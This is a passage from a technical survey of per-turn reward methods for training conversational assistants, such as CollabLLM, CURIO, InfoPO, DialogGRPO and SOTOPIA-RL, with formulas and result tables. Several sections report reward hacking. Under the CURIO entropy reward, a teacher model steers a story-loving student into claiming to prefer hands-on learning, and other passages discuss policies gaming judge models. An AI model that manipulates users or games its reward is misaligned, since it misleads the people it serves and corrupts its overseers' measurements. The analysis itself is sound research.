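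CoSIR's tests suggest a partial way around this limit. After training on rating tables, the models did better on tasks for which nobody had calculated the value of any message. A developer may need a known answer only during training, if the skill carries over. But the seven tests also had correct answers, so they don't show whether such training helps in conversations where people disagree about what a good result is.

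## Experiments with simulated users

When someone wants help with an essay or a restaurant booking, only that person knows what a good result would be, whereas a guessing game program stores the right answer. Developers therefore use a simulated user, so that the training program has access to the user's need while the assistant still has to find it out. Researchers score single utterances either by continuing the simulated conversation to see how it turns out, or by measuring how much the assistant learns from the user's reply.

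### Playing the conversation forward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by its average result over several possible continuations. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the assistant's reply $m_j$, the *multiturn-aware reward* of that reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j\mid g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid t_{1:j})}\bigl[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\bigr].$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $f$ is a continuation of the conversation, and $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. This is the average return after an action, or $Q(s,a)$ in the notation used earlier. A question that achieves nothing by itself therefore gets credit for the better answer it makes possible. The conversation score has three parts:

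$$R^*(t\mid g)\approx S(t,y_g)-\min\bigl(\lambda\,n(t),\,1\bigr)+R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

The term $S$ compares the finished work with a reference solution $y_g$, for instance by running tests on a program. $n(t)$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens bring a penalty of 0.5, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The untrained model averaged 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation, so the penalty may often have been at its maximum. For documents, the penalty stops growing at 10,000 tokens.

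Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues set a *lookahead window* of two further turns and averaged the scores of three continuations. Three is a small sample. Suppose, as in the earlier booking example, that asking about diet leads to a safe dinner 90% of the time and guessing 60% of the time. With three complete simulated continuations of each, asking would have the higher average 66% of the time, the two would tie 27% of the time, and guessing would have the higher average 7% of the time. With one continuation of each, asking would score higher only 36% of the time.

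GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The researchers tried several training algorithms, including *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both replies in a pair follow the same transcript, so the difference between their scores reflects what the replies contributed.

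To test the lookahead, Wu and colleagues trained other versions on document writing with rewards that score a reply immediately. One used a judge's rating of helpfulness, another the text's similarity to the target document, and a third the full formula with a window of zero. All three produced worse documents, longer conversations and lower interactivity ratings than the lookahead versions. A longer window generally helped, but it also required more computation, so the researchers chose two turns as a compromise.

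One example shows why the immediate rewards fail. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes common words, which the user did not want. The other asks what the user prefers. The helpfulness judge rated the code higher. The task score was zero for both replies, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of zero, the question scored slightly higher overall. With a window of two or three turns, it scored much higher, because by then the user had answered and the assistant had written the right function.

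### Results in simulation and with people

The following table compares the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on newly simulated conversations. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches the target, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
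| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report overall gains over the prompted model of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. These percentages are relative, and task performance rose by only 1.8 to 4 points. The rise in interactivity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training reward already included a judge model's rating of engagement.

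The researchers then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. One participant liked that the trained model raised things they had never thought of. Another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

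This is good evidence that the whole method helps real writers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lookahead, because no participant used a model trained on a final reward. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study can't show how many people would have lost patience with the questions and left.

A test on different material, a set of questions about short stories called Abg-CoQA, shows a drawback of asking for clarification more often. Some of the questions are ambiguous. In one story, a child goes to the zoo with their grandparents, and the question is where "they" went when they left. This could mean when they left the zoo or when they left the child. The model should ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous and answer it otherwise.

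| Model | Right action on ambiguous questions | Right action on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.26% | 90.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on code conversations | 52.84% | 72.32% |

After training on programming, the model also produced more clarifying questions in conversations about stories, but it did so needlessly in about 28% of the clear cases, up from about 10%. If asking needlessly and failing to ask when necessary are equally bad, the trained model does better overall only when at least a third of users' questions are ambiguous. By this measure, the untrained model would be better for a developer whose users mostly write clear requests.

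### Paying for knowledge of the user

CURIO, a method by Wan and colleagues, adds a reward for what the assistant learns about the user. In their main experiment, the assistant is a teacher, and a small language model plays a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After each student reply, another model reads the transcript and estimates the probability of each learning style. This *user model* stays fixed during training.

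Let $p_t(u)$ be the estimated probability of user type $u$ before turn $t$, $u^*$ the true type, $n$ the number of types, and $H(p)=-\sum_u p(u)\log p(u)$ the *entropy*, which measures uncertainty. The researchers define three differential rewards, which are based on changes, and three others.

| Reward | Formula | Uses the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Differential accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
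| Differential log accuracy | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*)-\log p_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Differential entropy | $H(p_t)-H(p_{t+1})$ | No |
| Accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*)-1/n$ | Yes |
| Entropy | $\log n-H(p_{t+1})$ | No |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+1}\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | No |

The last formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate has moved, regardless of direction. Wan and colleagues call a reward *grounded* if it uses the true type and *ungrounded* if it doesn't.

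Suppose the student likes stories, but the user model changes its estimate from 50% for each style to 90% for hands-on activities. Differential accuracy is then $-0.4$ and differential log accuracy is $-1.61$, using natural logarithms. All three ungrounded rewards are $+0.37$, the same as if the estimate had moved to 90% for stories.

Wan and colleagues compared five of the six rewards with a baseline trained only on a reward at the end of the lesson. A judge model compared pairs of lessons and chose the one that better suited the student's learning style. In separate comparisons, it chose the better lesson in general, without being told the style. The table shows how often each version beat the baseline.

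| Added reward | Better suited to the student | Better lesson in general |
|---|---|---|
| Differential accuracy | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Differential log accuracy | 74% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 40.5% |
| Information gain | 74% | 33% |
| Entropy | 48.25% | 64.75% |

With differential accuracy, the teacher learned to ask about the student's learning style in its first message. The baseline never learned to ask, since its final reward came from a reward model that ignored the student's style and so gave it little incentive to do so. Differential log accuracy was the only reward that improved both measures, even though the baseline was trained with a reward model built from the same criteria as the general judgments.

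Two of the rewards led to clear reward hacking. Conversations grew longer with the accuracy reward, which is based on the level of the belief at every turn. Lessons from models trained with differential log accuracy beat those from models trained with the accuracy reward 81.25% of the time in general quality.

With the entropy reward, the teacher pushed every student towards hands-on activities. In one lesson, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and proposes experiments, and the student then agrees that they learn best by doing things. This makes the user model confident, which is all the reward measures. The teacher beat the baseline 96% of the time with students who liked hands-on activities but 0.5% of the time with students who liked stories, for an average of 48.25%. The entropy version also had the best score for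 general quality, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it.

Wan and colleagues justify the differential rewards with the shaping theorem, but their formulas omit the closing deduction, and they multiplied the added rewards by 9. Under differential accuracy, raising the belief in the true style from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds 4.5 to the total, regardless of the lesson's quality. The lower general quality of those lessons is consistent with this change in the objective, but the change can't be the whole explanation, because differential log accuracy also lacks a closing deduction and quality rose under it.

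### Hiding the user's answer

CURIO needs a list of user types and, for its safer rewards, the true type. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, use a reward that requires neither. They measure how much the user's answer affects what the assistant does next. Let $o_t$ be the user's answer and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ the tokens of the assistant's next message. The question earns

$$r_t=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{p_k(o_t)}{p_k(\varnothing)},$$

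where $p_k(x)$ is the model's probability for the token $y_k$, given everything that comes before it, with the text $x$ in the place of the user's answer. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the text "No information found." The program doesn't generate a new message for the masked transcript. It takes the message that the assistant actually wrote and calculates how probable that message would have been if the user had revealed nothing.

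Suppose the assistant asks about diet, learns of the shellfish allergy and then searches for restaurants without shellfish. If each token of the search has a probability of 0.6 after the real answer and 0.3 after a masked answer, the reward for the question is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the assistant writes what it would have written without the answer, the reward is about zero.

The reward measures a question's influence, not its usefulness. A question still gets a reward if the assistant misunderstands the answer and acts on the misunderstanding. A question about window seats also gets one if the assistant's next message is about window seats. If an answer matters only three turns later, the question gets little or no reward, because the formula covers only the next message.

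Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the *mutual information* between the answer and the next message, or how much one reveals about the other. The proof uses the assistant's behaviour averaged over all the answers the user might have given as the baseline. The program instead uses a fixed placeholder and divides by the length of the message, so the equality is only approximate in practice. In tests with three other placeholders, such as random tokens, the average reward changed by less than 7%.

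A second theorem gives the least information that success requires. If the user has one of $M$ equally likely needs and the assistant must identify it with probability $1-\delta$, the rewards in the theorem must add up on average to at least

$$\log M-h(\delta)-\delta\log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. For four possible diets and a 90% success rate, this is about 0.95. The theorem doesn't say that collecting this much information is enough, and the experiments show that it isn't.

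### Keeping the information reward in check

The training algorithm adds the information reward to the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome:

$$\hat A=A^{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,g(\sigma)\,A^{\text{info}},\qquad g(\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome scores in the group, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. When all conversations in a group get the same score, the outcome advantage is zero and the *gate* $g$ is at its maximum of 0.5. This was common at the start of training. On two of the benchmarks, between 31% and 42% of groups had no variation in outcome. On $\tau^2$-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, the figure was 76% for one model and 81% for the other.

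On programming tasks, the gate reduces the weight of the information reward less than its description suggests. Kong and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 for these tasks. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can hardly exceed 0.5, and at that value the gate is still 0.27. The information reward therefore keeps more than half of its maximum weight even when the outcomes are as informative as possible. On $\tau^2$-Bench, where $T$ is 0.05, the weight does fall almost to zero.

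The table shows average scores over all the benchmarks for two small models. The strongest alternative differs between the columns, but both are reinforcement learning methods that compute one reward for the whole conversation.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Strongest alternative | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
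| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

Training with the information reward alone improved the larger model very little and left the smaller one slightly worse than before. Without the gate, the larger model did no better than the strongest alternative. The information reward therefore worked as a supplement, and its weight had to be controlled. The gains were large on ColBench, a set of programming tasks in which the assistant must ask about missing requirements. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 42.6% of these tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best alternative and 14.0% before training. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the lead over the best alternative was only about one percentage point.

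An obvious way to exploit the reward is to ask broad questions that bring long answers. Kong and colleagues examined the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards. With the gate, 58.8% of these turns were requests for a specific missing fact, such as an order number, and 12.4% were generic questions like "How can I help you today?" Without the gate, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and conversations grew from an average of 10.4 turns to 13.5. During training, the highest information rewards moved to the first few turns, so the models learned to ask early and then act.

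### Combining information and lookahead

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, combine a reward for information with an estimate of how the conversation will end. They started with real requests to a commercial assistant. More than half of a sample of 5,000 lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

To build their benchmark, VagueBench, the researchers took 4,930 complete requests and listed what each one specified, on average 1.4 goals and 4.6 details. They then removed information from the requests, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing item only when the assistant asks about it.

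Before training, a strong language model that can see the missing items proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. The simulated user answers them, and the program records what each answer reveals. Conversations that have uncovered the same items count as the same state, even if the questions came in a different order. The result is a map of possible conversations, from which the program calculates the reward for each question:

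$$R_{\text{turn}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(F_1^{(k)}-\lambda L_k\bigr)}_{\text{lookahead}}+\underbrace{\alpha\min(|\Delta|,\delta_{\max})}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The program computes the lookahead value by following $K$ random paths from the state that the question leads to. Path $k$ contains $L_k$ further questions, each with a penalty of $\lambda$. The final answer's $F_1$ score is between 0 and 1, and it falls when the answer omits something the user wanted or assumes something the user never wanted. The information gain counts the newly revealed items $\Delta$ up to a cap of $\delta_{\max}$, so that one question with a very rich answer doesn't dominate the comparison.

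A question that reveals nothing leaves the assistant where it was, with one turn fewer. It gets the average lookahead value at that point minus $\lambda$, with no information gain. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=0.05$ and the assistant has three possible questions:

| Question | Lookahead value | New items | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the user's goal | 0.70 | 1 | 0.80 | +1.14 |
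| Reveals two minor details | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 | +0.16 |
| Reveals nothing | – | 0 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | −1.30 |

The cap gives the model an incentive to split questions up, a side effect similar to that of clipping in reward shaping. If the cap is two items, one question that reveals four items earns an information gain of 0.2, while two questions that reveal two each earn 0.4 in total. The penalty for each question partly offsets this incentive.

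The training method, DialogGRPO, trains the model to reproduce each recorded question, weighted by $e^{\hat A/\beta}$, where $\hat A$ is the advantage. With $\beta=1$, the weights in the example are 3.1, 1.2 and 0.27. Every weight is positive, so the model learns by imitating the stronger model that wrote the questions, with much more emphasis on the good ones. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that the method differs from copying the stronger model.

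The results also suggest that imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The table covers requests with nearly all the information removed and complete requests, where asking a question is usually a mistake.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when it is complete | $F_1$ of final answer to vague request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
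| Imitates only the best paths | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

Imitating the best conversations raised answer quality from 0.38 to 0.63, and the per-turn rewards added 0.04. Prompting made the model ask questions more often, even when nothing was missing, while training taught it to recognize when something was missing.

Removing either part of the reward made the model somewhat worse. Without the lookahead value, $F_1$ fell from 0.67 to 0.60, although the model uncovered almost as many items per question. It had learned to ask for details that were easier to get but less important. Without the information gain, $F_1$ hardly changed on these very vague requests, but on requests that lacked only a clear goal, it fell from 0.64 to 0.60 and the number of items uncovered per question fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

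Some of the skill carried over to other datasets. On MultiWOZ, a set of booking and travel dialogues, the success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%. On ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, the model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%, but still left most of the ambiguities unaddressed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the CollabLLM model on VagueBench. It asked for clarification on only 4.4% of the very vague requests, compared with 82.0% for the same base model trained with DialogGRPO. The comparison favours DialogGRPO because its training used requests of this kind. But the CollabLLM model had asked for clarification on about half of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA, so a model that often asks on one test may rarely do so on another.

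### A critic that knows what the user wants

A simulated user's hidden information can also improve the critic, the network that predicts how well a conversation will go. In *SWEET-RL* (2025), the critic scores each turn using information that the assistant doesn't have. The critic is used only during training, so the assistant doesn't come to depend on the hidden information.

In the booking example, such a critic removes two thirds of the noise. Suppose half of all diners have an allergy, and a guess always works for diners without one and 20% of the time for diners with one. Guessing then succeeds 60% of the time, as before. A critic given only the transcript must predict 0.6 after every guess, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.24 around this prediction. A critic that is also given the diner's allergy status predicts either 1 or 0.2, which lowers the average variance to 0.08. A lucky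 guess is then no longer credited as a good decision.

The same paper introduced ColBench, which includes both programming and website design. *SWEET-RL* reports gains of 6 percentage points over the best competing algorithms, both in the share of programs that work and in how often its designs win a comparison. The hidden information only guides the scoring of turns, so the objective is still the final result. The assistant gets no separate reward for learning about the user that it could exploit, although errors in the critic could still mislead it.

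### Do people answer as simulated users do?

All these methods assume that a language model simulating a user answers an assistant's questions roughly as a person would. Wu and colleagues told their simulated users to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and give the necessary details when the assistant asked for them. The simulated user in VagueBench answers every relevant question truthfully and never volunteers anything else. Zhang and colleagues point out that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to explain, and that their preferences may change during the conversation, so they regard their own gains as a likely upper bound.

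The direction of the error isn't always so clear. Real people often volunteer information, so an assistant trained only with users who wait for questions may keep asking about things a real user was about to mention. The participant who had to repeat information to the CollabLLM model had a related problem.

Kong and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They kept the trained assistant the same and changed the user, first by giving GPT-4o-mini stricter instructions and then by replacing it with the stronger GPT-4.1.

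| Simulated user in the test | UserGym | ColBench | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as in training | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The assistant's performance didn't fall sharply with an unfamiliar simulated user. On $\tau^2$-Bench, however, the better user raised the score by four points, about four times InfoPO's lead over the best alternative method. Users in this benchmark sometimes have to operate tools themselves, and a weak simulated user makes mistakes that no assistant could prevent. Some of the failures attributed to the assistant in such a benchmark are therefore the simulated user's. Both simulated users were language models from the same company, so the test provides little evidence of how the assistant would perform with people.

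The CollabLLM study allows a more direct check, because it tested the same three assistants with simulated users and with people. Both kinds of user did best with the trained model, but the results differed for the model that was only prompted to ask questions. In simulation, its document conversations used 12% fewer tokens than the untrained model's. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, so they spent about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the untrained one. Participants complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. Tokens and minutes are different measures, but a simulated user doesn't get tired of repeated questions, and a token count leaves out the effort of answering them.

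The agreement about the trained model is also less independent than it seems, because the instructions Wu and colleagues gave participants made them behave more like the simulated users. Participants were asked to share their notes gradually rather than all at once, and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. Someone who normally puts everything into the first message, or who ignores questions, might benefit less from the model.

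Simulated users may also be too easy to influence. The student in CURIO who loved stories gave up that preference after one remark from the teacher. If real students are more stubborn, an assistant can earn rewards in training for behaviour that would only annoy them. A study could settle much of this by training two assistants with the same simulated user, one with per-turn rewards and one with a final reward, and then letting people use them without instructions on how to behave.

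### What the scores cost

The methods differ greatly in how much computing they need for each scored utterance.

| Method | Extra work during training |
|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Three simulated continuations of up to two turns for each candidate reply |
| CURIO | One estimate by the user model after each user reply |
| InfoPO | Two probability calculations for each turn, with and without the user's answer |
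| DialogGRPO | A map of possible conversations, built once before training |
| SWEET-RL | Training and running a critic |

Lookahead takes the most computation when it requires generating new continuations. With a window of two turns and three continuations, scoring one reply in CollabLLM takes up to six new user messages and six new assistant replies. Comparing two replies at each of five turns can therefore take 60 user messages and 60 assistant replies, plus the judge model's ratings. The same conversation without lookahead would contain five of each.

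InfoPO needs no additional messages. Calculating the probability of existing text is much faster than writing new text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Kong and colleagues found that training took about 1.63 times as long on average as without the information reward. CURIO also needs no extra conversation, but its user model must read the growing transcript after every reply.

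DialogGRPO does most of its computation in advance. With four questions at each point and five turns, a tree of all possible conversations would have 1,024 endings. But a typical request contains about six goals and details, so there are at most $2^6=64$ different sets of revealed items, and merging points that have the same set keeps the map small. The developer can then train several models on the map without running the simulated user again. However, the map contains only questions that another model generated, so the assistant gets no feedback on new questions of its own.

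An alternative to training is to calculate the value of each question while the assistant is in use. BED-LLM does this for 20 Questions. At each turn it generates 15 possible questions and up to 15 possible answers to the puzzle, then selects the question with the highest *expected information gain*. This is the reduction in uncertainty averaged over the possible replies, so it doesn't depend on which reply the user actually gives. With 15 equally likely animals, a question that is true of seven of them has an expected gain of almost 1 bit, compared with 0.35 bits for "Is it a cat?"

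*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used the same quantity as a per-turn reward, together with a reward for finding the answer. The trained model no longer has to calculate this quantity, and it played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained models were not consistently worse than BED-LLM and beat it in two of four comparisons.

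The speed is useful only if the skill extends beyond 20 Questions. Hartmann and colleagues tested their models in the role of a doctor who questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and it committed to wrong answers less often. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at about 54%, and it became slightly more overconfident. BED-LLM's calculation would have to be adapted to each new task, but a model that has learned mainly to play 20 Questions may need new training too.

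## Experiments in which rules or a judge model score each utterance

Most of the rewards described so far need a known answer or a record of what the user wants. A conversation meant to comfort someone or reach a compromise often has neither. Designers can still score each utterance with written rules for a good message or with a judge model.

### Three rules for a good reply

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) presented an early set of rules for scoring each utterance. The experiments used small neural networks trained on subtitles to write replies. These networks often answered "I don't know" whatever the question, and when two of them talked to each other, they soon began to repeat themselves.

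Let $a$ be a speaker's new utterance, $p_i$ the same speaker's previous utterance and $q_i$ the partner's reply to it. The three rewards are

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a),\qquad r_2=-\log\cos(h_{p_i},h_a),$$

$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid q_i,p_i)+\frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i\mid a).$$

- **Ease of answering** ($r_1$): $S$ is a list of $N_S=8$ dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in reply $s$. The reward is high when the utterance makes these replies improbable. If their tokens have a typical probability of 0.1, $r_1$ is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.
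- **New information** ($r_2$): $h$ is the list of numbers with which the network represents an utterance. A speaker who repeats the previous utterance gets 0, and one who says something different gets more.
- **Coherence** ($r_3$): the first term measures how well the utterance fits the conversation. The second uses a network trained to guess the previous message from the reply. A generic reply scores badly on the second term because it could follow almost anything.

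The second reward approximates Grice's maxim of quantity, and the third approximates his maxim of relation. The first is closest to the maxim of manner, since an obscure message is likely to get the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". But it also favours ending with a question, which no maxim requires. None of the three approximates the maxim of quality, so a false statement can score as well as a true one.

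Li and colleagues gave the rewards weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The weighted total over a conversation measures how well two networks kept up a varied and relevant exchange. The networks had no task to complete, so the total can't measure task success. Scoring each utterance also did little to assign credit to individual utterances, because the training formula multiplied each utterance's term by the total for the whole simulated conversation.

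Human judges preferred the new network's conversations 72% of the time and those of an older network, trained for coherence alone, 12%. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%, so judging one reply at a time would have missed most of the improvement. The new network's simulated conversations also lasted longer, 4.48 turns instead of 3.40. This is weaker evidence, because a conversation counted as over when a speaker produced a dull or repetitive line, which the rewards directly discouraged.

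The networks still repeated themselves despite the rule against repetition. In one conversation, they kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The rule compares only consecutive utterances by the same speaker, so it doesn't detect a loop of several different lines. Li and colleagues concluded that hand-written rewards can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from people would be better.

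### Dividing up the result afterwards

A judge model can take more into account than a short list of rules. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to train a 7-billion-parameter model on SOTOPIA, a collection of role-plays between two characters with private goals. In one role-play, Naomi wants Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. After each role-play, GPT-4o scores how far a character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

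To produce the training data, GPT-4o first plays both characters in 100 scenarios. When a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads the whole transcript and rates how important each utterance was to the result, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. The reward for an utterance $a_t$ in conversation $\tau$ is

$$r_t=G\cdot\mathcal A(a_t,\tau),$$

where $G$ is the goal score and $\mathcal A$ is the importance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

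A reward model then learns to predict $r_t$ from only the conversation up to and including the utterance. The policy first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then trains with GRPO. During GRPO, the policy writes 16 versions of the next utterance, and the reward model scores each one.

Yu and colleagues compared this *direct* attribution with three other ways of turning the goal score into rewards. The table shows the rewards each method would give if a character had a goal score of 8 and three utterances of importance 3, 1 and 0. The last column shows the trained models' average goal score on the 14 hardest scenarios. Training by imitation alone gave an average of 6.76.

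| Attribution | Rewards in the example | Sum | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets $G$ | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 5.61 |
| Singular: the most important one gets $G$ | 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the utterances share $G$ | 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each gets $G$ times its importance | 8, 2.7, 0 | 10.7 | 7.21 |

Only direct attribution improved on imitation. Uniform attribution probably did badly because its reward model has to predict the final score from an unfinished conversation. It will predict nearly the same score for all 16 versions of an utterance, and GRPO then magnifies the small differences between those scores, which may be mostly error. The experiment doesn't test ordinary training on a final reward, in which the policy receives the actual outcome of its own conversation.

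With scaled attribution, an utterance earns less when the character's other utterances were also useful. Direct attribution avoids this problem, but its rewards add up to the goal score multiplied by the total importance of the character's utterances, not to the goal score itself. A conversation with five important utterances can therefore have a higher sum than one that reaches the same goal score with two. The policy still has no direct incentive to prolong a conversation, because the algorithm optimises each utterance separately and never adds up the rewards.

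The formula also can't give a negative reward, so an utterance that ruins a negotiation scores no lower than a greeting, which gets 0. GRPO can still make that utterance less probable if the other versions of it score higher.

### Ratings made with hindsight

The ratings improved on imitation only when GPT-4o was given the whole conversation, including how it ended. The trained model's goal score was then 7.81. When GPT-4o rated each utterance using only the conversation so far, the score was 6.69, slightly below imitation. In both cases the reward model was given only the conversation so far, so the difference came from the ratings it had learned to predict.

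A judge who knows how a conversation turned out may overrate a lucky guess. But the reward model is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average rating over similar conversations, including those in which the guess failed. It estimates what usually follows an utterance, as the lookahead rewards do in the experiments with simulated users, but it learns this from recorded conversations.

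GPT-4o's ratings also agreed fairly well with people's. Four annotators rated the utterances in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93.

The score of 7.81 comes from the full method, which averages rewards for three dimensions: achieving the goal, improving the relationship, and learning something new and important. The method first rescales each dimension's rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the minimum and maximum used for rescaling come from a single conversation, as the printed formula suggests, $G$ cancels out, and the best utterance in a failed conversation gets the same reward as the best one in a successful conversation.

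Rewarding the relationship alone raised the goal score to 7.24, about as much as rewarding the goal itself. Yu and colleagues argue that the dimensions capture different parts of a good conversation and that combining them makes the reward model more robust. Their results show that the weights matter, although they write that the weights have little effect. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth dimension, believability, lowered it to 6.30.

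Another test doesn't support the claim about robustness either. When each reward model picked the best of several replies from the imitation model, the combined reward model reached a goal score of 6.85, compared with 6.97 for direct attribution of the goal alone and 7.20 for scaled attribution. It is therefore unclear why equal weights did so well in training, and some of the lead may be luck.

### The judge's score and the human score

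GPT-4o wrote the conversations that the policy imitated, rated the utterances and scored the final test. The policy might therefore have learned to produce utterances that GPT-4o rates highly instead of learning to reach its goals. Yu and colleagues argue that no reward hacking took place and offer three kinds of evidence.

They first replaced the judge in the final test. With each of five judge models, the full method scored 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than training on the goal alone. They then replaced the partner in the role-play, again with five models. The full method scored higher with all five, but by only 0.10 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests make it unlikely that the policy was exploiting a quirk of one judge or partner.

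Human annotators scored 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced each one. The first row of the table shows SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method that combines imitation with further training on the model's own conversations.

| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Direct attribution, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 |

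The first improvement was similar in both sets of scores, at 0.39 points from people and 0.37 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score rose another 0.60 points from goal-only training to the full method, while the human score rose only 0.09. The two sets of scores correlated most strongly for the full method, at 0.87, but this shows only that people and GPT-4o ranked its conversations similarly, not that the average score is right.

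The human study is too small to show whether there was an improvement. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages, each of 28 conversations, has a standard error of about 0.5. The human results are then compatible both with no improvement and with one as large as that in GPT-4o's scores.

The tests with other judges can't rule out a preference that many language models share, such as one for longer utterances. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 52 after goal-only training and 77 with the full method. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy did not collapse into short, formulaic replies. But if judge models tend to favour long, friendly messages, the scores from all five would have improved. Comparing messages of equal length would help separate these explanations.

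The full method also made characters worse at keeping secrets, which none of its three rewards measured. SOTOPIA scores secret-keeping from 0 if a character reveals nothing to −10 if it reveals critical secrets. Over all 90 scenarios, this score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after the full method, while the goal score rose from 7.80 to 8.57.

### How far a reply moves the user

Emotional support aims to change how the user feels, so several researchers have rewarded that change. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) used hand-designed rewards, including one for the emotion in the user's next message. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a judge model instead in *MICA*, and first called their method MAPO.

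A simulated user starts with three needs: to be understood (cognitive), to be comforted (affective) and to be encouraged to act (proactive). Three coordinates represent these needs, and at $(0,0,0)$ the user needs nothing more. After each reply, the judge model decides how much to add to each coordinate. The reward is the reduction in distance from zero:

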